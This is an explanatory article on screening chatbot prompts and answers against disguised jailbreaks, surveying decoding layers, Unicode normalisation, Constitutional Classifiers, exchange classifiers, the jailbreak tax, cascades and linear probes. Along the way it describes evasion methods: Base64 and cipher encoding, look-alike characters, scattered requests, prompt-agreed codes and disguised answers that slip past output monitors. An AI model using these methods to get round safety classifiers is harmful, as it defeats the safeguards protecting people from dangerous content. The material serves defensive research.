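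Suppose a message to the restaurant consists of the words "house sauce" in disguise. The layer works through these steps:

1. It tries to decode the message as Base64. If the message is aG91c2Ugc2F1Y2U=, this gives "house sauce", and the layer skips to step 4.
2. If that fails, a program that recognises 75 languages identifies the language. If it is Zulu, a translation service turns the message into English.
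3. Otherwise the layer tries every Caesar shift. "Krxvh vdxfh" becomes "jqwug ucweg" after one step back, "ipvtf tbvdf" after two and "house sauce" after three. The layer keeps the version that the language detector finds most like English. Ordinary English already wins with no shift at all, so it passes through unchanged.
4. Llama Guard judges the result.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on attack prompts. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters, here about 4 million. Training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

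For the test, they took 1,879 harmful requests from four public collections and disguised each one in ten ways, which gave 18,790 attack prompts. Three of the ten were the encodings above, five were templates such as role play, and two hid the request in program code. They used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning, 10% for validation and the remaining 80% for the test.

| Filter | Attack prompts blocked | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
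|---|---|---|
| DecipherGuard | 94% | 1.12% |
| Llama Guard | 58% | 0.13% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39% | 0.90% |
| Perplexity filter | 29% | 26.75% |

"Blocked" means that the filter flagged the prompt. The test did not include a chatbot, and some of the prompts that got past the filter would have failed anyway because a chatbot would have refused them or been unable to decode them.

The last column comes from 2,000 ordinary instructions. Yang and colleagues combine the two columns by multiplying the share of attacks blocked by the share of safe prompts passed and taking the square root, which gives DecipherGuard 96% and Llama Guard 76%. Small false-positive rates barely affect this score. With Llama Guard's rate of 0.13%, DecipherGuard would have scored only half a point higher. If the restaurant received 10,000 legitimate messages a day, Llama Guard would wrongly block 13 of them and DecipherGuard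 112.

### How much the decoder contributes

Yang and colleagues also tested the two components separately. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7% of the attacks. Adding the decoding layer raised this to 76.2%, and fine-tuning without the decoder raised it to 92.3%. Both together reached 94.1%, so the decoder added less than two points to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

The decoder can help with only three of the ten kinds of attack, so an overall gain of 19 points means a gain of about 62 points on those three. Llama Guard alone caught 13% of them on average, so with the decoder it must have caught about 75%, which closes most of the gap to the 82% it catches on plain harmful requests.

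The fine-tuning result is more worrying. If the fine-tuned model had blocked every attack of the seven other kinds and none of the encoded ones, it would have scored 70%. To reach 92.3%, it must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded prompts without any decoding. A model of this size is very unlikely to have learned to read Base64 from a small sample of attacks. It more likely learned to treat text that looks like this as unsafe, since the fine-tuning data contained only attack prompts, all labelled "unsafe". Such a model would also block a harmless question in Base64.

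The false-positive test could not reveal this because its 2,000 safe prompts were all in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave harmless encoded or foreign-language messages to future work. A fair test would pair harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, as *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does in its examples. It pairs a Base64 string containing a malicious instruction with one that decodes to "Hello World", and a request containing a disguised technical term with a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses.

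Two other features of the test favour DecipherGuard. The same 1,879 requests appear in different disguises in both the training and the test data, so the model may have recognised some of them. Yang and colleagues also never left one kind of attack out of the training to test how the filter handles a kind it hasn't seen.

DecipherGuard blocked 99% of the Base64 prompts, 85% of the Caesar prompts and 76% of the Zulu prompts. The Base64 and Caesar versions of a prompt should decode to the same English sentence, so the 14-point gap between them probably comes from the search for the right Caesar shift. A language detector can easily misjudge a short message.

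A smaller system gives cleaner evidence for decoding. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 33 million parameters to turn each prompt into 384 numbers, which a simple classifier then judges. The training data contained no encoded attacks. On 100 harmful prompts in Base64, the classifier caught 7% without decoding and 100% with it, and the preprocessing took less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt. The safe prompts were again ordinary instructions. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of false positives. Its precision figure implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 120 of 2,000 safe prompts, but elsewhere it reports that every safe prompt scored far below the threshold.

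### Partial and nested encodings

Yang and colleagues fixed their three encodings in advance, and these do not include Morse code, reversed text or leetspeak. Even a known encoding can get past the layer if it covers only part of the message, because the published algorithm gives each decoder the whole message. If a guest writes an ordinary English question with only "sauce" in Base64, the message as a whole is not valid Base64, and the language detector finds English with no shift, so the text goes to Llama Guard with "sauce" still encoded. ArtPrompt also disguises only one word.

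A filter can look for encoded fragments, as Ahmed and colleagues do, but it is hard to tell which fragments are encoded. Their published rule treats any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet as a possible sign, and that alphabet includes all the ordinary letters, so the word "Menu" matches. Decoding it produces three bytes that are not valid text, so the filter also needs to check whether each result is readable.

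Attackers can also apply one encoding on top of another. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, the input scanner missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent codes of web addresses. The study proposes a decoder for each, but it did not test nested encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64. According to the study, a filter could catch those only by applying its decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result at every level.

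The number of decoded versions to check grows quickly. With ten decoders, a filter that tries every combination up to three layers deep produces 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions of a message. Ahmed and colleagues report that a check by Llama Guard 2, an earlier version, takes 255 milliseconds, so checking all the versions one after another would take almost five minutes. Most combinations produce gibberish, which a quick test for readable text can discard. The operator can also skip decoding for messages that look normal by a measure such as Zychlinski and Kainan's characters per token, although this may miss partly encoded messages.

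False positives are harder to avoid than delay. Each added decoder makes it more likely that an order number or a web link will decode into something that resembles words. A sensible filter would include only the encodings that the protected model can read directly and stop after two or three layers of decoding. No published test shows how detection and false positives change as an operator adds decoders. Some ciphers have too many keys for a filter to try, such as arbitrary letter substitution, which has about 4 × 10²⁶.

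### Look-alike and invisible characters

An attacker can also disguise a word without a cipher. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin "a". If an attacker replaces the "a" in "sauce" with it, a person sees no difference, but the tokens change and a blocklist no longer finds the word. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, have the same effect when inserted between letters.

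Unicode normalisation reduces variants of a character to a single version. According to *Data interference* (2025), the form called NFKC first breaks characters down into plainer equivalents with the same abstract meaning, then recombines accents with their letters. For example, it turns a Gothic "𝔗" into an ordinary "T". But *Stringalign* (2026) explains that look-alike letters remain separate characters under every form of normalisation. A Cyrillic "a" in "sauce" would therefore stay Cyrillic.

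*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that NFKC had no effect on an attack that used look-alike letters against a detector of AI-written text. The study added a table that replaces each common look-alike with its Latin counterpart. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. These steps exactly restored 97% of documents attacked with zero-width characters. One detector had wrongly labeled 98.5% of human texts as AI-written when they contained such characters, and cleaning reduced this to 1%.

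Both studies concern AI-text detectors, and a jailbreak filter might respond differently to the cleaned text. But the cleaning is the same, and the results are good enough to make it a standard first step. The scanner in the payment study caught look-alikes, zero-width characters and full-width letters, although its list shows only whether it detected each type, not how often.

Papers disagree on how much to remove. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes the zero-width ones. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that removing all zero-width characters can damage Indian scripts and some emoji, which need them to join their parts. It recommends targeting the patterns attackers use instead. The narrower rule is better for a restaurant with Hindi-speaking guests.

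An operator can also normalise a copy of the prompt for the filter and send the original to the chatbot. If a guest asks for crème brûlée, only the filter's copy loses the accents. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions and raising an alert when normalisation has removed control or format characters, because their presence may be a sign of an attack. *DeBERTa-ConPara* at first normalised its training texts as well, but found that this removed the examples that could teach the detector about attacks. It now trains on raw text and normalises only when the detector is in use.

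None of this helps with "s4uc3", which consists of ordinary letters and digits. A filter could replace each 4 with an "a", but that would also turn "a table for 4" into "a table for a", so the filter would have to check both the altered version and the original.

### Turning ASCII art into an image

A word drawn with text characters cannot be decoded with a lookup table. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues propose using optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in scanned documents, but they leave this and their other proposed defences for future work. Such a filter would render the message as an image in a fixed-width font so that the strokes line up, have a vision model read the word, and put the word back into the sentence for the guard model.

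Recognition tests suggest that the image does help. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 3,526 drawings of things such as animals and buildings, with four possible answers for each. Random guessing would score 25%, and people scored 98%.

| Model | Drawing as text | Drawing as image | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 83% | 82% |
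| GPT-4o | 43% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 40% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 25% | 35% | 37% |

Luo and colleagues found a similar gain for GPT-5-mini, from 62% to 84% averaged over subjects. For most models in the table, adding the text to the image made the result slightly worse, so a filter should probably send the image alone.

The small open models that an operator could afford to run on every message are much weaker. The original Qwen-VL scored 52% on images, but its successor of the same size scored only 35%. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to training that favours reading small print. A model trained this way picks out the individual asterisks but misses the letter they form. Conventional OCR could well fail in the same way, since it also looks for printed characters.

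There are two partial remedies. When Jia and colleagues reduced the resolution until the individual characters blurred, the newer Qwen model's score rose from 35% to 52%. Fine-tuning the model on about 12,000 ASCII drawings raised its score to 76%. An operator could similarly fine-tune a model on drawn letters, which are easy to generate in large numbers.

But recognising a cat from four options is different from reading an attacker's word, and the vision models in Hua and West's test did poorly on average at reading drawn words. No published test has put an image-reading step in front of a guard model and measured both the attacks it stops and the harmless messages it blocks. The idea is promising if the vision model is strong, but it remains unproven for cheap models.

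### Asking a language model what the message means

Fixed decoders need a separate rule for every disguise, while a language model can handle many of them with a single instruction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having a separate model answer "What is the actual request?", although they propose this for requests that an attacker has split into pieces. Paraphrasing sends the rewritten text to the chatbot, but here the restated request would go only to the filter, so the chatbot would still receive a legitimate customer's original wording.

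Strong models can decode the prompt. In a small test in spring 2025, Nguyen and colleagues sent ten harmful requests in Base64 to 14 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded them and refused with a warning.

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole method. A language model first summarises the tactics in a message, such as assigning the chatbot an amoral role. The filter compares this summary with a database of summaries from known jailbreaks and retrieves up to five similar cases. A language model then judges the message's true intent, using these cases as examples.

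Xiang and colleagues disguised harmful requests with eight jailbreak methods. The attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against their filter, 42% against Llama Guard and 25% against Intention Analysis, a simpler defence in which the model states the user's intention and then answers. The false-positive rates were 2.2% for their filter, 8.3% for Llama Guard and 35% for Intention Analysis. These rates are more informative than DecipherGuard's 1.12% because Xiang and colleagues' safe prompts included harmless requests disguised with jailbreak methods, as well as questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

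The poor result of Intention Analysis suggests that stating the intent is not enough by itself, and that the examples from known attacks account for much of the benefit. The averages cover all eight methods together, so they do not show how well the filter decodes. No published test appears to give a restating model both harmful and harmless messages in each of a range of ciphers and report the results for each one.

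This method requires at least two calls to a language model before the chatbot can begin its answer, and the model doing the restating must be able to read about as many formats as the chatbot. An attacker could also include instructions aimed at that model, such as a request to report that the guest only wants to book a table. An operator can reduce this risk by having the guard model judge the original message as well, with the restatement as additional evidence.

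## What does screening the answer catch that screening the prompt misses?

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer usually has to be readable to be useful. Suppose a guest uses Base64, ASCII art or a newly invented cipher to ask a restaurant's chatbot for the sauce recipe. If the attack works, the chatbot replies with ingredients and cooking times in plain English. An output filter that recognises the recipe stops all three attacks without decoding the requests.

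An output filter can also ignore attacks that fail. If the chatbot refuses, or misreads the drawing and recommends a soup, the answer contains no recipe and can go to the guest. When a guest innocently asks what a Base64 string means, an input filter has to decode the string or treat it as suspicious, while an output filter only has to check an ordinary English sentence.

Some harmful answers follow prompts that look harmless even when decoded. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) mentions conversations that escalate slowly, harmless questions that a model answers in too much detail, and hidden instructions in web pages or documents that the model reads while it works. A filter that checks only the user's message misses all of these.

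An output filter should easily catch answers to ArtPrompt attacks, because models draw ASCII art too badly to answer in it. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only defences applied to the prompt.

Output screening loses some of its advantage when the answer is disguised too. The models Wei and colleagues tested already replied to Base64 prompts in Base64, and a filter that searches for the exact wording of a recipe would find nothing in such a reply. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o had access to a secret string. A filter that first decoded the expected encodings stopped every leak in those encodings but none in ROT13, which was not on its list. That filter also looked only for one known string, whereas most operators need a filter that can judge what an answer means, however it is worded.

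### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. A trick that works only once is much less dangerous, because a person without expertise would need correct answers to many such questions to carry out a complex process.

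Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The restaurant's constitution might permit questions about allergens and about tomato sauces in general, and forbid the quantities and cooking steps of the house sauce. The developers then turn the rules into training data:

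1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes prompts for every category on both lists, and then answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals.
2. The developers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
3. They add a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers, and fine-tune the two classifiers on the whole collection.

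The second step addresses mismatched generalisation, the gap between the formats a model can read and those its safety training covers. A developer who learns of a new way to disguise prompts can generate thousands of labelled examples of it without collecting any by hand. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust as they added more kinds of variation.

Including examples generated from the list of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%. These harmless examples help because a classifier that confuses mustard with mustard gas needs a lenient threshold to keep false positives down, and that threshold lets more attacks through.

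Like Llama Guard, the input classifier is a language model that reads the prompt inside a template and gives a verdict. Besides forbidden requests, it blocks prompts that try to set up a code with the model or get an answer that nobody can understand without the prompt. The template also includes an instruction to flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand. These rules protect the output classifier, which reads only the answer. The input classifier can apply them without decoding anything, but a student who wants to practise ciphers with the chatbot would also trigger them.

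Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on attacks with disguises they had left out of the training data. The output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar attacks. One explanation they give is that only the prompts were new, while the answers looked much like those in training, which is the defender's advantage in practice. The other is that these attacks tended to make the model answer less sensibly, which made its answers easier to flag. In a sample of prompts from red-teaming, an input classifier alone cut the attack success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

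### Judging an unfinished answer

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, distinguish full detection, which judges the complete answer, from partial detection, which can stop an answer midway. With full detection, the operator must either make the user wait or show the text and withdraw it later, when the user may already have copied it. The restaurant can make users wait, because its chatbot writes three sentences at a time and the delay is only a second or two. The wait would be much longer for a service that writes long reports or programs.

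Anthropic's output classifier uses partial detection. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, the sauce recipe might score like this:

| Answer so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Our house sauce | 0.04 |
| Our house sauce starts with roasted tomatoes | 0.30 |
| Our house sauce starts with roasted tomatoes, 800 grams | 0.75 |
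| Our house sauce starts with roasted tomatoes, 800 grams, and 40 grams of | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the guest learns how many tomatoes to buy but never sees the second ingredient. If the second line had continued with "and contains no nuts", the score would have dropped again. A threshold of 0.25 would have cut off that harmless answer too.

Lenin and colleagues point out that screening an answer as it streams adds two kinds of error. The filter may stop an answer that would have remained safe, or it may stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen the harmful part.

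It is also hard to say what the right score for an unfinished answer would be. Sharma and colleagues give every partial answer the label of the complete one and minimise

loss = λ × L + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. L is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the classifier close to a normal language model, and λ is its weight. Because the system cannot undo a decision to stop, the training gradually replaces the current estimate with the highest one so far.

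Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain a difficulty with such labels in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's successor system. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless words, but only one becomes harmful. The shared beginning has the label 1 in one example and 0 in the other, so an estimate of 0.5 minimizes the loss. If 30% of the answers that begin "Our house sauce starts with" go on to reveal the recipe, the best estimate is 0.3. The classifier therefore learns to forecast whether an answer will become harmful, even when nothing forbidden has appeared yet.

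Developers disagree about whether a filter should forecast harm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an answer are, so that it can stop the answer before the first forbidden detail. Lenin and colleagues take the opposite approach. They mark the first character of the harmful passage in each training answer, then label every token before it safe and every token from it onwards unsafe. Their filter stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. Forecasting should stop attacks earlier, but it will probably also stop more answers that would have turned out fine. Developers might prefer it only if revealing even the first detail would be harmful.

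A filter that screens an answer as it is generated can still let part of it out before stopping it. Li and colleagues trained a monitor on 29,000 prompts and answers with every word labeled, because filters trained on complete answers do worse on fragments and tend to stop late. After reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer, their monitor was about as accurate as detection on the full answer. The harmful answers in their collection are about 416 words long, so 18% is about 75 words, which could contain much of a short recipe.

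Sharma and colleagues measured the leak more directly. They cut off the answers to 10,000 attacks where their output classifier would have stopped them, then had a language model judge the text before the cutoff. It found 117 harmful fragments, which they reported as a failure rate of 1.17%. That rate is a share of all attacks, including those the input classifier had already blocked, so the rate among answers the output classifier stopped midway must be higher.

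Output screening also depends on the software around the classifier. During red-teaming of an earlier version, a deployment error let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words of English, after the classifier had flagged the answer. This made it look as though one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Scattered requests and disguised answers

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing found in the 2025 system. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, otherwise harmless text, so that no single passage looked suspicious to the input classifier, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer. Anthropic had already seen signs of this in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Ciphers and encodings were among the most successful ways around the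 output classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised answers, including those in Base64, can be understood without the prompt. The operator can run a decoding layer on these answers or block encoded answers altogether, since the restaurant's chatbot has no reason to reply in Base64. A simple statistical check, such as Zychlinski and Kainan's characters per token, might work better on answers than on prompts, because guests paste all sorts of text into the chat window while the operator can control how the chatbot writes. Zychlinski and Kainan tested only prompts, so this is an inference. The check would not help a coding assistant, whose users often need encoded text.

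Other disguises make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Suppose a user and the chatbot agree that colours stand for ingredients. "Two parts red to one part green" then reveals part of the recipe, but an output classifier that reads only the answer detects only a remark about colours. A decoding layer cannot help, because the key is in the prompt. The input classifier should block the agreement, because its training includes attempts to set up a code. But it has to recognise the attempt before the model has written anything, and attackers can scatter the agreement through harmless text, just as they can with a request.

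Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the problem to judging prompts and answers separately when the attack lies in the connection between them.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it. It works in three steps:

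1. Before the model answers, the classifier judges the prompt alone, as an input filter would.
2. While the model writes, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far.
3. If it flags the exchange at any point, the system stops the answer.

The system stores its computations for the prompt, so it does not have to reprocess the prompt for every batch. Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier worked well on whole exchanges and used it without special training.

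In the colour example, the exchange classifier receives both the agreement and the sentence about red and green, so it can detect that the answer contains quantities for a sauce. An attacker then needs a disguise that hides the meaning even from a classifier that has the key, which is considerably harder than hiding it from one without the key.

Context also helps with scattered requests, because the model has to put the pieces together to answer, and traces of this often appear in the answer. If a guest spreads the words "house sauce recipe" across a long message about opening hours, the reply may begin by repeating the reassembled question. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model started to respond, because the reassembled text resembled the ciphers their classifier had learned to block.

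Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt with the exchange classifier as with the older pair, but it used 50% more compute. Context may not explain all of the improvement, because the size of the model changed too. The exchange classifier screened both prompts and answers with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a smaller model.

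Showing a classifier the prompt also creates a risk that it will learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in their own filter. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in their first training set, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well in training by judging the prompt alone. When they tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Guessing at random on each answer would get 25% of pairs right, and a filter that ignored the answers would get none, because it would give both the same verdict.

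They corrected this with 106,043 new examples, in which every safe answer was paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. In an early attempt, the safe and unsafe answers came from different language models. The filter's score on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but its results on six standard tests barely moved. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to writing style, which the filter could use to tell the two models apart. When both answers in a pair came from the same model, false positives on the six tests fell by 38%. The corrected filter still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, one of the six.

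If the restaurant's filter had this fault, it would block the chatbot's refusal whenever a guest asked for the recipe. The fault matters less to Anthropic, whose classifier is supposed to block forbidden requests anyway.

An exchange classifier also has to be able to use the key to decode the text. Anthropic's newer classifiers are versions of Claude Haiku, its smallest model family, and may guard a larger model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. The classifier can still flag an exchange it can't decode as unintelligible, as its instructions require, but it then has to treat harmless and harmful ciphers alike.

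### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguise makes a model's task harder and often makes its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, which consists of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two techniques that scattered the question and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first technique removed about 85% of the model's margin over guessing and the second removed about half.

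Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

By this formula, Opus 4 lost about 56% of its accuracy under the first technique and 34% under the second. It is hard to check whether a weapon recipe is correct, so Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers they could mark. In their tests, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was no smaller for the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters than for those with 8 billion and 70 billion.

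Zhu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion a year later. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five sets of questions related to biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Their results on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all the jailbreaks, show the trend:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Jailbreak tax |
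|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

The two studies probably disagree because they tested different attacks. None of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested was a cipher. The ones that reduced accuracy most had another language model rewrite the request, which can change the question itself, and a stronger model cannot recover information that the rewriting has removed. A cipher preserves the question exactly, so the loss of accuracy depends mainly on how well the model decodes it. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found a strong correlation between successful decoding and correct answers. Base64,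 Morse code and digits in place of letters barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy, though a few complicated ciphers were still hard for all of them.

Stronger models lose less performance under encoded jailbreaks. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because Opus 4.6 under a jailbreak did better than Opus 4.5 without one. An attacker who loses a few points on a new model may still get better answers than anyone could get from its predecessor.

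The test is less informative about disguised answers. Zhu and colleagues' catalogue lists only eight of the 28 jailbreaks as disguising the output, and the graded answer was a single letter from a list of options. To get past an output filter, an attacker needs the model to disguise a long answer. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) found that models reason poorly when they write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. Small losses in accuracy also add up over a long set of instructions. If a model gets each step of a ten-step recipe right 95% of the time, it gets the whole recipe right about 60% of the time. At 88% per step, that falls to about 28%. An attacker may be able to find some of the errors by asking again.

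Long tasks provide some direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 biology research tasks that required many steps and web searches. When the prompt contained only an encoded instruction, the model decoded it once and did the rest in plain language, which a monitor could read. They then revised their prompts with examples and instructions to stay in cipher throughout. With these prompts, nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, reduced the model's score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. ROT13 was the exception and reduced it by less than 2%. The model still kept returning to plain language, and only 28% to 77% of its turns remained encoded, depending on the cipher. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

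The exchange classifier and the jailbreak tax also reinforce each other. On 25 harmful biology prompts, most jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. Some complicated ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of attempts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. However, one automated attack that uses no cipher evaded the classifier almost every time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on accuracy loss as a safeguard unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

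## How can every exchange be screened at an affordable cost?

Running a language model to filter every prompt and answer can cost a sizeable fraction of what the chatbot itself costs. Anthropic reported that the two classifiers it introduced in 2025, one for prompts and one for answers, raised the cost of running its models by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the exchange classifier that replaced them used 50% more computation than the older pair. If the pair they tested also added 23.7%, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%.

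How much screening adds to the cost depends on the size of the filter relative to the model it protects. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that screening every exchange with an equally capable model could double the cost. A much smaller filter costs little but can decode fewer encodings than the protected model. Developers have tried to avoid this trade-off by using the expensive filter on only a few exchanges, by reusing computations the protected model has already made, and by having that model assess its own conversations.

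### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. Suppose the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs c, and the cheap one passes on a share e of the traffic. Then

average cost per exchange = c + e × 1

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage was a model that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the second stage on everything.

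The first stage makes up 77% of that total, so halving the share of traffic it passes on would save only another 12%. A first stage that cost nothing would reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.10.

The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The second-stage classifier was newer and ran more efficiently, so it would have been three times cheaper even without a first stage. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 calculated above. The gap may come from rounding, or flagged exchanges may be longer than average.

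The first stage, like the statistical filters, can raise many false alarms, because a flagged exchange only gets a second check. Missed attacks are more serious because they never reach the second stage. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade stops 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses in the cascade about as often per attempt as in the exchange classifier alone.

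The first stage is the smallest model in the system and probably the worst at decoding, so it could pass a Base64 request that the second stage would have decoded. An operator can reduce this risk by also escalating every message that looks encoded, which can be judged, for example, by its number of characters per token.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very small classifier that needs no language model of its own. To process a token, the protected model computes thousands of numbers in each of its layers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

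z = W · ψ + b
p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If there were only two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0 and 1.5 and a constant of −2, the score z would be 0.5 + 3.0 − 2 = 1.5 and p would be about 82%.

A probe takes little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Each activation requires one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

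A single token can produce a misleadingly high score. If a guest writes that the lasagne was "to die for", the score might jump at "die". During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens in a 16-token window score −3 and the other scores 9, the average is −2.25 and the estimated probability is about 10%. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability over 99.9%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only has to store one number instead of the last 16 scores.

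The other change concerns the training loss. Each training example again has a single label for the whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight the tokens by how harmful the probe rates them:

loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates as in the 2025 classifiers, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

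Suppose the averaged score is −3 after "Our house sauce starts with", −2 after "roasted tomatoes" and 4 after the exact quantities. The third position then receives 99.7% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average of the three penalties.

| Label of the answer | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the answer is harmful, the probe has correctly recognised the quantities, and the weighted loss hardly penalises it for the harmless opening. If the answer is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it much more than the plain average would. This suits a filter that checks text as it is written, because a single alarm stops the answer. The probe also can't avoid the penalty by rating everything harmless, because the weights always add up to 1. A harmful answer scored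 −3 throughout would have a loss of about 3.

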